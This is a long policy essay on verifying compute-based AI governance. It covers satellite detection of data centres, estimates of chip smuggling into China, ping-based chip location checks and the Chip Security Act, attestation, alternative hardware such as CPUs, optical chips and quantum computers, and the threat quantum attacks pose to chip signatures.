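Export controls and compute thresholds work only if someone notices when a company breaks them. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is detectable because frontier training takes so many chips and so much power. The largest data centres are still detectable, but individual chips are harder to track, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them to China. Officials have almost no way yet to check from outside what a chip is computing.

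### What satellites and permits reveal

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. If an image shows 50 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the site cannot use more than about 100 megawatts for long, or 75 if a quarter of the units are spares. An H100 needs about 1,750 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 75 megawatts could supply about 43,000 of them.

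In the United States, analysts can also get figures from building permits, air-quality permits for backup generators and utilities' filings, sometimes before construction starts. They have fewer such documents for China, so estimates such as Epoch AI's for Huawei's Horinger site depend more on the images.

An analyst can't tell from cooling equipment which chips a data centre contains. At 75 megawatts and the same overhead, a site full of Nvidia's A100s from 2020 would have the computing capacity of about 24,000 H100s, while one full of B300s would have that of about 54,000. So even an analyst who knows a site's exact power can be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two.

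Owners rarely publish both the number of chips and the power supply, so such estimates can rarely be checked. xAI said in 2024 that its first cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s, and the regional power authority approved a supply of 150 megawatts. The rule above gives 86,000 chips for that supply, 14% below xAI's figure. Aerial images can also correct official statements. The mayor of Memphis said in 2025 that only 15 of the gas turbines at the site were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, then published thermal images showing 33 giving off heat.

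Satellite images are good at finding the giant sites where companies concentrate their compute, but they could not pick out every site able to cross California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This is a bigger limitation than their imprecision. By the figures in the section on costs, a run of that size needs 40 to 50 megawatts if it lasts 100 days, about as much as 40,000 American homes, but only 11 to 14 megawatts if it is spread over a year. Many data centres that have nothing to do with AI use that much.

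They also don't show how the owner divides the chips between training, experiments and customers. Outsiders knew a good deal about Anthropic's total capacity but still overestimated how much of it went into training Claude.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Most AI chips sold abroad never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. They may be sold to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

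Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls.

The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips in them gives a minimum. Researchers must then estimate what share of all smuggling these schemes represent. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips and half of all smuggling stayed hidden, the total would be 200,000. If 90% stayed hidden, it would be a million.

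Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China, the most detailed available, is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute available to China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips could make up between a tenth and more than half of it. Feldgoise's colleagues cite an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 alone.

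Earlier estimates were wider still. A simulation by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that a concerted effort could bring in anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The top of this range was about 4% of expected world production in 2025 (CNAS 2023). With more cases to work from, the institute later gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 (CNAS 2025). The upper end of the early simulation has turned out closer to events than the lower end.

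Even the low estimates suggest that existing enforcement misses a great deal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can help investigators follow a single delivery but cannot confirm where thousands of chips are years later.

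### How a ping locates a chip

Location verification would make the chips themselves help. The leading method times a signal between a chip and a server whose position is known. Suppose a buyer has declared that an H100 is in Kuala Lumpur:

1. A trusted "landmark" server in the city sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
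3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. So

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server, and one that replies within five is at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 kilometres from the city, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds cannot be in China.

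Real replies take longer because light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The signing step needs particular care, because an unexplained delay of 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 kilometres to the possible distance.

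The method is also less certain near borders. The Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres from Hanoi, so even if a chip replied to a server in Hanoi within one millisecond, there would be some doubt about which country it was in. Replies to several servers in different places would narrow down the chip's location.

Location verification is fairly close to use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s, which can already prove their identity cryptographically. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judges that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. The institute considers delay-based methods less precise than GPS but harder to spoof, because the landmark server measures the delay itself rather than relying on the chip's reported position.

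### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five types of monitoring: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives video as an example of the security problem, because AI can now fabricate footage.

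The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, probably because each visit is expensive. An inspector on site can learn a lot quickly. If 2% of a site's chips were missing, checking 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip 87% of the time. But an inspector has to travel to each site for every check, while a server can ping thousands of chips every day.

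A ranking that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on any single guess about costs or smuggling rates. But it doesn't show how much smuggling either method would stop, and Feldgoise thinks the size of the deterrent effect can't be known. The team expects location checks to help mainly by giving BIS leads and making smuggling more expensive.

CSET also found that pings have serious limits. For example, a ping can reach only a chip that is switched on, connected to a network and running the right software. A missing response is a reason to investigate, but the chip may be broken or in storage. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections as a follow-up, and would let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

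A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also claims that tracking is infeasible at scale, but that claim is weaker after the CSET study. Location checks cannot address China's use of rented chips abroad, which may be as large a source of compute as smuggling. That requires rules for cloud companies, and the Commerce Department announced one on remote access on 16 November 2026.

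### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. By December 2026 it was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, takes language from the Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill was not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week.

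The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a programme of inspections. The requirement covers new exports, and applies to chips already abroad only when someone re-exports or transfers them.

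Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects to the "periodic" inspections in the text. A site's owner can prepare for a visit on a known date, so nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at short notice. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered in the House in June would have begun with a study of possible mechanisms, in consultation with three other departments and the public.

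The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

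Nvidia's actions fit Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across sites and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America. A year later, days before Huang's testimony, the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the identity and location of these providers' chips for audits by BIS.

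It is therefore hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general. The industry's objection is stronger against a requirement that the checks resist determined tampering, which is harder than keeping records for cooperative customers. The bill's wording allows for this difficulty, since the Commerce Department could accept inspections where no technical method was good enough.

### Security, privacy and foreign buyers' trust

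Nvidia has also argued that chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any feature that lets outsiders communicate with a chip gives attackers something to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text expressly does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder how a chip works.

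That reply is correct about the bill, and a ping cannot switch a chip off. But some supporters of location checks see them as a first step. The IAPS paper suggests that regulators could one day combine them with new on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow chips in forbidden places. A foreign buyer might reasonably worry more about what a later law could add to the same software than about this bill.

The privacy risk depends on how much a check reveals. An exact position could expose a military or commercial site, and regular checks could show when a company moves equipment. CNAS proposes a narrower check in which the owner proves only that a chip is not in China. A ping suits this because it sets a maximum distance from a server without giving an address, and it doesn't need access to the data or models on the chip.

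Loss of trust may be the larger commercial harm. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether security mechanisms would also preserve other countries' trust in American technology.

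Buyers who distrust American chips have few alternatives for now, so most customers who want large amounts of compute would probably accept a location check. They might look for other suppliers once those existed. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes letting countries that might otherwise face restrictions buy chips in return for accepting security features on them.

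### Proving what a chip computed

Attestation could help a regulator find out whether a chip had trained a model above a threshold, which the chip's location alone would not show. When an H100 starts in its secure mode, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings. The chip then uses its built-in key to sign the fingerprint together with a random number from whoever is checking. The checker compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

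Companies already use this to assure customers that a cloud provider cannot read their data. Combined with similar reports from the server's CPU, it can also show that a machine loaded a particular program and set of weights. But it doesn't show what the program does. Training a language model and simulating the weather both involve large matrix multiplications, so someone still has to examine the code to tell which one the program is doing.

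In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a whole training run. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector would repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and check whether it led from one saved copy to the next. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the records for 5% of them are false. Repeating 100 intervals would have a 99.4% chance of exposing at least one false record, at 1% of the run's cost. For a run of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price assumed earlier, that is about $1.4 million.

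Repeating the training may not reproduce the original result exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order the second time. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The records also cover only the run that the developer declared. To rule out an undeclared run, the inspector would have to account for all of the developer's other chips, which means first solving the problem of locating them.

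Other proposals would have the hardware limit what its owner can do:

| Mechanism | What it could show or enforce | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which chip replied and which software it loaded | Product |
| Fleet monitoring software | Roughly where a cooperative customer's chips are | Product |
| Ping-based location checks | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Demonstrated on H100s |
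| Repeating parts of a training run | That a declared run used the declared data and compute | Research tests on small models |
| Licences that expire | That a chip stops or slows after a set number of operations unless a regulator renews its licence | Proposal for AI chips; Intel has sold licences that unlock features of its CPUs |
| Limits on links between chips | That chips cannot join a cluster above a set size | Proposal |

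Only the last two could stop a forbidden training run, and they also most resemble the kill switch that Nvidia and foreign buyers fear. Serving a large model to many users also takes groups of closely linked chips, so a limit on links between chips strict enough to prevent large training runs could make ordinary use more expensive.

These mechanisms all have to withstand an owner with unlimited physical access to the chip. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company extracted signing keys that Intel server processors use for attestation. Attestation works well when the owner of a machine wants to reassure a customer. It would need stronger hardware, and probably inspections for tampering, before a treaty or an export control could rely on it against an uncooperative owner.

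### Consumer GPUs and training across several sites

Detecting a large training run also depends on its chips having to be in one place. Consumer GPUs are a challenge to this because many millions of them are spread across homes and offices. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, has about a fifth of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so about 140,000 of them would match the 29,000 H100s in the 10^26 FLOP example.

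Limited memory and slow communication make them much less useful than that suggests. Each card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the 70-billion-parameter model during training would take 35 cards. With the simple method described in the section on chips, each copy of the model must send 280 gigabytes after every adjustment to the weights. That takes more than six hours at a home upload speed of 100 megabits a second, compared with 5.6 seconds in Meta's cluster.

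Newer training methods need far less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site adjusts the model several hundred times on its own before exchanging results with the others. With 500 adjustments between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because distant sites can generate attempted answers and send back only text.

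The largest published training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 of 2024 had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It ran on H100s in data centres, not on gaming cards. Covenant-72B, published in early 2026, had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a two-hundredth of California's threshold and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

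Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would close the thousandfold gap in compute in five years. But the fast growth started from tiny experiments, and each further step needs participants with more expensive hardware. These projects have recruited participants openly, so they were easy to find even though no single site was large.

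Large companies usually split training between sites because one location cannot supply enough power. Google said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several data centres. Epoch AI estimates that this run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI also said that it used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, but it has not published how much compute it used. Microsoft has since connected very large sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre so that they can train models together.

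Each of Microsoft's sites is large enough to see from space, so spreading training across them hides little. An analyst using satellite images would mainly underestimate the largest possible run by treating the sites as separate. A run at California's threshold would be harder to detect if it were split across ten 5-megawatt sites, since each would look like an ordinary data centre. The developer would still need tens of thousands of AI chips, so a regulator would have to rely on chip sales records and location checks instead of satellite images.

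## Whether a new kind of computer would weaken these controls

The controls described so far assume that frontier models train on tens of thousands of specialised digital chips. Little has been published on what would happen if that changed. In a 2024 footnote, Sastry and colleagues said they thought quantum computing was distant and poorly suited to training, called optical computing mostly speculative, and expected brain-inspired chips to depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to govern AI through its chips and lists quantum computing as a long-term threat to the cryptography in proposed off-switches for those chips. Rager and Webster argue that brain-inspired hardware may play a significant role in running AI.

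Four cases, with rough numbers, show how much these controls depend on the hardware. In each, a developer wants the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. With H100s at 40% utilisation, this takes 29,000 chips and about 51 megawatts. The question in each case is whether outsiders could still detect the compute, suppliers could still deny it to someone, officials could still measure it, and a few companies would still control the supply.

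### A frontier run on ordinary CPUs

Intel's Xeon 6980P, the server CPU in the earlier comparison, can do 262 trillion FLOP/s with its matrix units, so the run would need about 110,000 of them. Each draws up to 500 watts, so with the same overhead as a GPU site they would use about 140 megawatts. At an assumed $12,500 each, they would cost $1.4 billion, about twice as much as the H100s. These figures depend on the CPUs also reaching 40% utilisation, which nobody has shown at that scale.

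Using CPUs would weaken excludability most. Manufacturers ship more than 10 million servers a year, mostly for websites, databases and other ordinary work, and this run would take 55,000 servers with two CPUs each. The supply is also less concentrated, because Intel, AMD, Amazon and Huawei all design server CPUs. A 140-megawatt site would be easy to see but hard to tell apart from an ordinary cloud data centre. Officials could still count the operations as they do now.

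The case depends on the matrix units. If the same CPU had only its ordinary arithmetic units, the run would take 1.8 million CPUs and 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Export rules could also cover CPUs with matrix units. At its base rate, the Xeon has a total processing performance of 262 × 16 = 4,192, which is within the range of the less strict 2023 limits if its performance density is high enough. Without the matrix units, the figure would be about 520, below every limit.

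Home computers are a less likely route. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building checks on treaty compliance into AI chips, says that training AI across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

### An efficient chip from older factories

Suppose that an analog or optical chip could train frontier models with a hundredth of the H100's energy per operation. Both the ability and the energy saving are assumptions, since such chips have so far trained only very small models. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the run would still take 29,000 chips, each drawing 7 watts. If each were only as fast as Lightmatter's optical processor, the run would take about 440,000.

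The power saving would depend on the rest of the data centre. AI chips account for about 40% of a site's power, so if only the chips improved, the site would still use about 31 megawatts. If the memory, networks and cooling improved by the same factor as the chips, it would use 0.5 megawatts, about as much as 400 American homes. Such a site would be indistinguishable from many other commercial buildings in satellite images.

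The supply chain would also change. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that optical chips have larger features than leading digital chips, and that China has plenty of the older machinery needed to make optical chips. A research line that Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced in June 2025 can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. Assuming ten working processors per wafer, which is a guess, that line could make the 29,000 faster chips in three months, or the 440,000 slower ones in almost four years.

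China also has about half of the world's capacity to make older types of chip, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, though many of those factories would need new equipment to work with optical materials. The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026) describes a new laboratory in Shanghai as part of an effort to get around US export controls.

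Some bottlenecks could remain. If an optical processor needed high-bandwidth memory to supply its weights, its maker would depend on the same three companies that Nvidia does. An analog in-memory chip stores the weights itself, but this takes a lot of silicon. IBM's 64-core chip holds about 4 million weights, so one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 17,000 of these chips.

Measuring the compute would be difficult too, because the EU and California thresholds don't specify how to count an analog multiplication. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to brain-inspired chips, which process information in irregular spikes. If such a chip keeps learning while in use, an inspector has no final set of weights to examine.

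Their argument is convincing for chips that learn this way, but less so for IBM's NorthPole, their main example. In the test they describe, NorthPole ran an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters in 4-bit arithmetic, and a regulator could count those operations in the usual way.

### A quantum computer that can learn

The proven quantum advantages in learning save memory or samples, but none provides a faster way to train a language model. If a quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could nevertheless replace the training run, it would need about 160,000 physical qubits, based on the 541 physical qubits per logical qubit estimated from the Helios results. That is about 1,700 times as many as Helios has. If the qubits were superconducting, and each refrigerator held 10,000 of them and used 50 kilowatts, including its electronics, the machine would need 16 refrigerators and 0.8 megawatts.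 These figures are guesses about hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Nobody could find such a machine by its heat. But officials might know about it anyway, because few organisations could build one and its suppliers would know the buyer. The parts they could track depend on the type of qubit:

| Type of qubit | Cooling | Specialised equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | About 0.01 to 0.02 kelvins above absolute zero | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3, microwave electronics |
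| Trapped ions | Lasers cool the ions; some machines also chill the trap to between a few kelvins and a few tens of kelvins | Lasers, vacuum systems, trap chips |
| Neutral atoms | Lasers cool the atoms inside a chamber at room temperature | Powerful lasers, precise optics, vacuum systems |
| Photons | None for the light itself, but the best detectors work at a few kelvins | Detectors, optical chips, light sources |

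Superconducting machines have the clearest bottleneck, because a handful of companies, including Bluefors in Finland, make most of the large dilution refrigerators they use. These refrigerators need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mainly from the decay of tritium. The US export rule of September 2024 covers powerful dilution refrigerators as well as quantum computers. Lasers and vacuum equipment have many other buyers, so restricting them would be more disruptive.

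No company has a position in quantum computing like ASML's in chipmaking, and a country cut off from one type of qubit could try another. Chinese researchers have already built their own superconducting machines, including the 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0.

Quantum computers are currently easier to control than one would expect from their supply chain, because most users reach them through the cloud. These users send their programs to machines run by companies such as IBM and Quantinuum. The companies can check who the customer is, read the program and refuse to run it.

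### An algorithm that needs a hundredth of the compute

The fourth case needs no new hardware. If a better algorithm cut the work 100-fold, the run would take 10^24 FLOP, which 290 H100s could do in 100 days using about 0.5 megawatts. The chips would fit in 37 servers and cost about $7 million to buy, or $1.4 million to rent for the run. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is 1,000 times the number this run would need.

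Detection and exclusion would both fail. Officials could still count the operations, but the total would be a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. TSMC and Nvidia would still dominate the supply of new chips, but that would hardly matter to someone who already had a few hundred. The cases can also combine, since with this algorithm about 1,100 Xeons could do the run without any AI chips.

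*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that an agreement only has to govern the moving frontier. Like the earlier argument that the leaders stay ahead, this doesn't help keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

| Case | Machines | Power | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Concentrated supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 29,000 | 51 MW | Usually | Largely, despite smuggling | Yes | Yes |
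| Ordinary CPUs | 110,000 | 140 MW | Visible, but resembles other data centres | No | Yes | Partly |
| Efficient analog or optical chips | 29,000 to 440,000 | 0.5 to 31 MW | Probably not | Not from China | Not under current laws | No, unless memory remains a bottleneck |
| Quantum computer | One, with 160,000 qubits | 0.8 MW | Not by its heat | Yes, while few exist | Qubits can be counted, but not compared with FLOP | Partly |
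| Better algorithm | 290 H100s | 0.5 MW | No | No | Yes, but below the thresholds | Yes, but with little effect |

The algorithm is the most pressing of the four because it extends an existing trend. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 100-fold reduction takes about four years. The analog and quantum cases depend on machines nobody has built, and officials would probably see the factories or prototypes first. CPUs are available now, but a developer who could get AI chips would have little reason to pay twice as much.

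### Hiding a program from the operator

A quantum cloud company may not always be able to read its customers' programs. In 2009 Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi showed how a customer could use someone else's quantum computer without revealing the calculation, which researchers call blind quantum computing.

The customer needs a small device that prepares single qubits and sends them to the operator. Each qubit carries a secret angle, chosen at random from the eight multiples of 45°. The operator entangles the qubits in a standard pattern that doesn't depend on the program. The program itself is a list of angles at which to measure them, and the customer disguises each one:

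1. Suppose that the program calls for a measurement at 45° and that the qubit's secret angle is 90°. The customer adds them to get 135°.
2. The customer tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, adds another 180°, which swaps the meanings of the two possible results. The instruction is now 315°.
3. The operator measures the qubit at 315° and returns the result. The customer swaps it back and uses it to work out the next instruction.

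Whatever the program is, all eight possible instructions are equally likely, so the operator learns only an upper limit on the program's size. This secrecy follows from quantum physics and doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. It requires that the customer has a quantum connection to the machine and that the device doesn't leak the secret angles. Stefanie Barz and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2012 with four photons.

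Later methods let a customer with only an ordinary computer hide a program, but their secrecy depends on an unproved assumption, usually that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve "learning with errors". This is the problem of finding hidden numbers from linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong.

With blind computing, a cloud company could still check a customer's identity, limit the number of qubits and the running time, and cut the customer off. But it could no longer allow chemistry and forbid code-breaking, for example, unless it accepted only readable programs. A government could require that, though it would put customers with legitimate secrets at some disadvantage.

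### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

Another result helps whoever wants to check a quantum computer. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev proved that an ordinary computer can verify a quantum computer's answer even when the calculation is too hard for it to repeat. The quantum computer first encodes its work in a state that passes certain simple measurements only if the answer is right. The difficulty is making sure that it really performs those measurements:

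1. The verifier sends a function in which every output comes from two different inputs. Only the verifier has the key needed to find both.
2. The quantum computer applies the function to a superposition of inputs, measures the output and reports it. This leaves it with a superposition of the two matching inputs, linked to the state that encodes its work.
3. The verifier chooses at random between two requests. One asks for either of the matching inputs, as a test of honesty. The other asks for a different measurement, which the verifier uses the key to decode.

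The quantum computer has to report the output before it knows which of two requests will follow. To cheat reliably on both requests, it would have to solve the learning-with-errors problem. The verifier repeats the procedure until its chance of being fooled is negligible.

Anthropic recently tested this assumption indirectly by looking for attacks on lattice cryptography, which is based on learning with errors and related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports a quantum attack that is much faster on very large problems in some versions with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, which Mahadev's proof uses, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case that this version is secure.

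An inspector could use classical verification to confirm that a foreign quantum computer had correctly solved an agreed problem. But the operator would have to cooperate, and the machine would need far more reliable qubits than any has today. Like repeating part of a declared training run, this method only checks what the operator has declared, so an inspector could not use it to find undeclared calculations the machine ran at other times.

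Blind computing hides a customer's work from the operator, and so from a regulator that relies on the operator. Verification lets whoever sets the problem check the answer. Researchers have combined the two by hiding test calculations among the real ones, so that a customer can check the answer without revealing the program. This check would help a regulator only if the regulator were the customer.

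### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

A quantum computer could also undermine controls on digital chips. Attestation and location checks rely on digital signatures. A chip signs with its built-in secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The H100 uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are secure only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

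Shor's algorithm can work out a private key from its public key, both for elliptic-curve signatures and for RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could therefore copy an H100's identity without physical access to the chip. A laptop in Kuala Lumpur could then answer location checks for a chip that was in China. The attacker could also forge firmware signatures to make a chip accept altered software.

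Proposed off-switches would be weakened most. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip check a regulator's licence with elliptic-curve signatures, using a public key permanently written into the chip. Anyone who derived the regulator's secret key could issue valid licences for every chip with the matching public key.

No existing quantum computer comes close to being able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that this would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week, and Helios has 98 qubits. But hardware takes a long time to replace. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A design begun now would therefore come into wide use between 2032 and 2035, when some developers expect to have large error-corrected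 quantum computers.

Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve:

| Signature | Mathematical basis | Does Shor's algorithm break it? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Factoring | Yes | 384 bytes |
| ECDSA, 384 bits | Elliptic curves | Yes | 96 bytes |
| ML-DSA, highest security level | Structured lattices | No | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data | No | 7,856 bytes |

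The extra bytes would hardly matter to a data centre, but signing time could. A location check allows 150 kilometres of distance for each millisecond of delay. ML-DSA needs a varying number of attempts to produce a valid signature, so a slow security circuit could make the location estimate less precise. The smallest version of SLH-DSA can take an ordinary CPU core more than 100 milliseconds, which would add more than 15,000 kilometres to the distance allowed. SLH-DSA is better suited to signing firmware, because the manufacturer signs each version once and the chip only has to check the signature.

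Chips already in use are harder to fix. An H100 could in principle create a post-quantum key and sign it with its old key, but it would have to do this before anyone could forge the old signatures. If the circuits that check firmware at start-up accept only the old kind of signature, the owner would need a new chip. Post-quantum signatures also wouldn't stop someone from physically extracting a key.

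Recent attacks are a reason to make the signature method replaceable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that no production system used. Anthropic's later attack on structured lattices applies in principle to ML-DSA, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that breaking even the smallest version this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, using the highest practical security level and combining signatures with different mathematical foundations.

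In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so their statement doesn't show whether the findings affect the signatures in AI chips. They said the findings leave the US post-quantum standards intact and pose no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster and to make their cryptography easier to replace. Operators can often replace cryptography in software with an update, but they can replace a chip's cryptography only if its designers planned for that.
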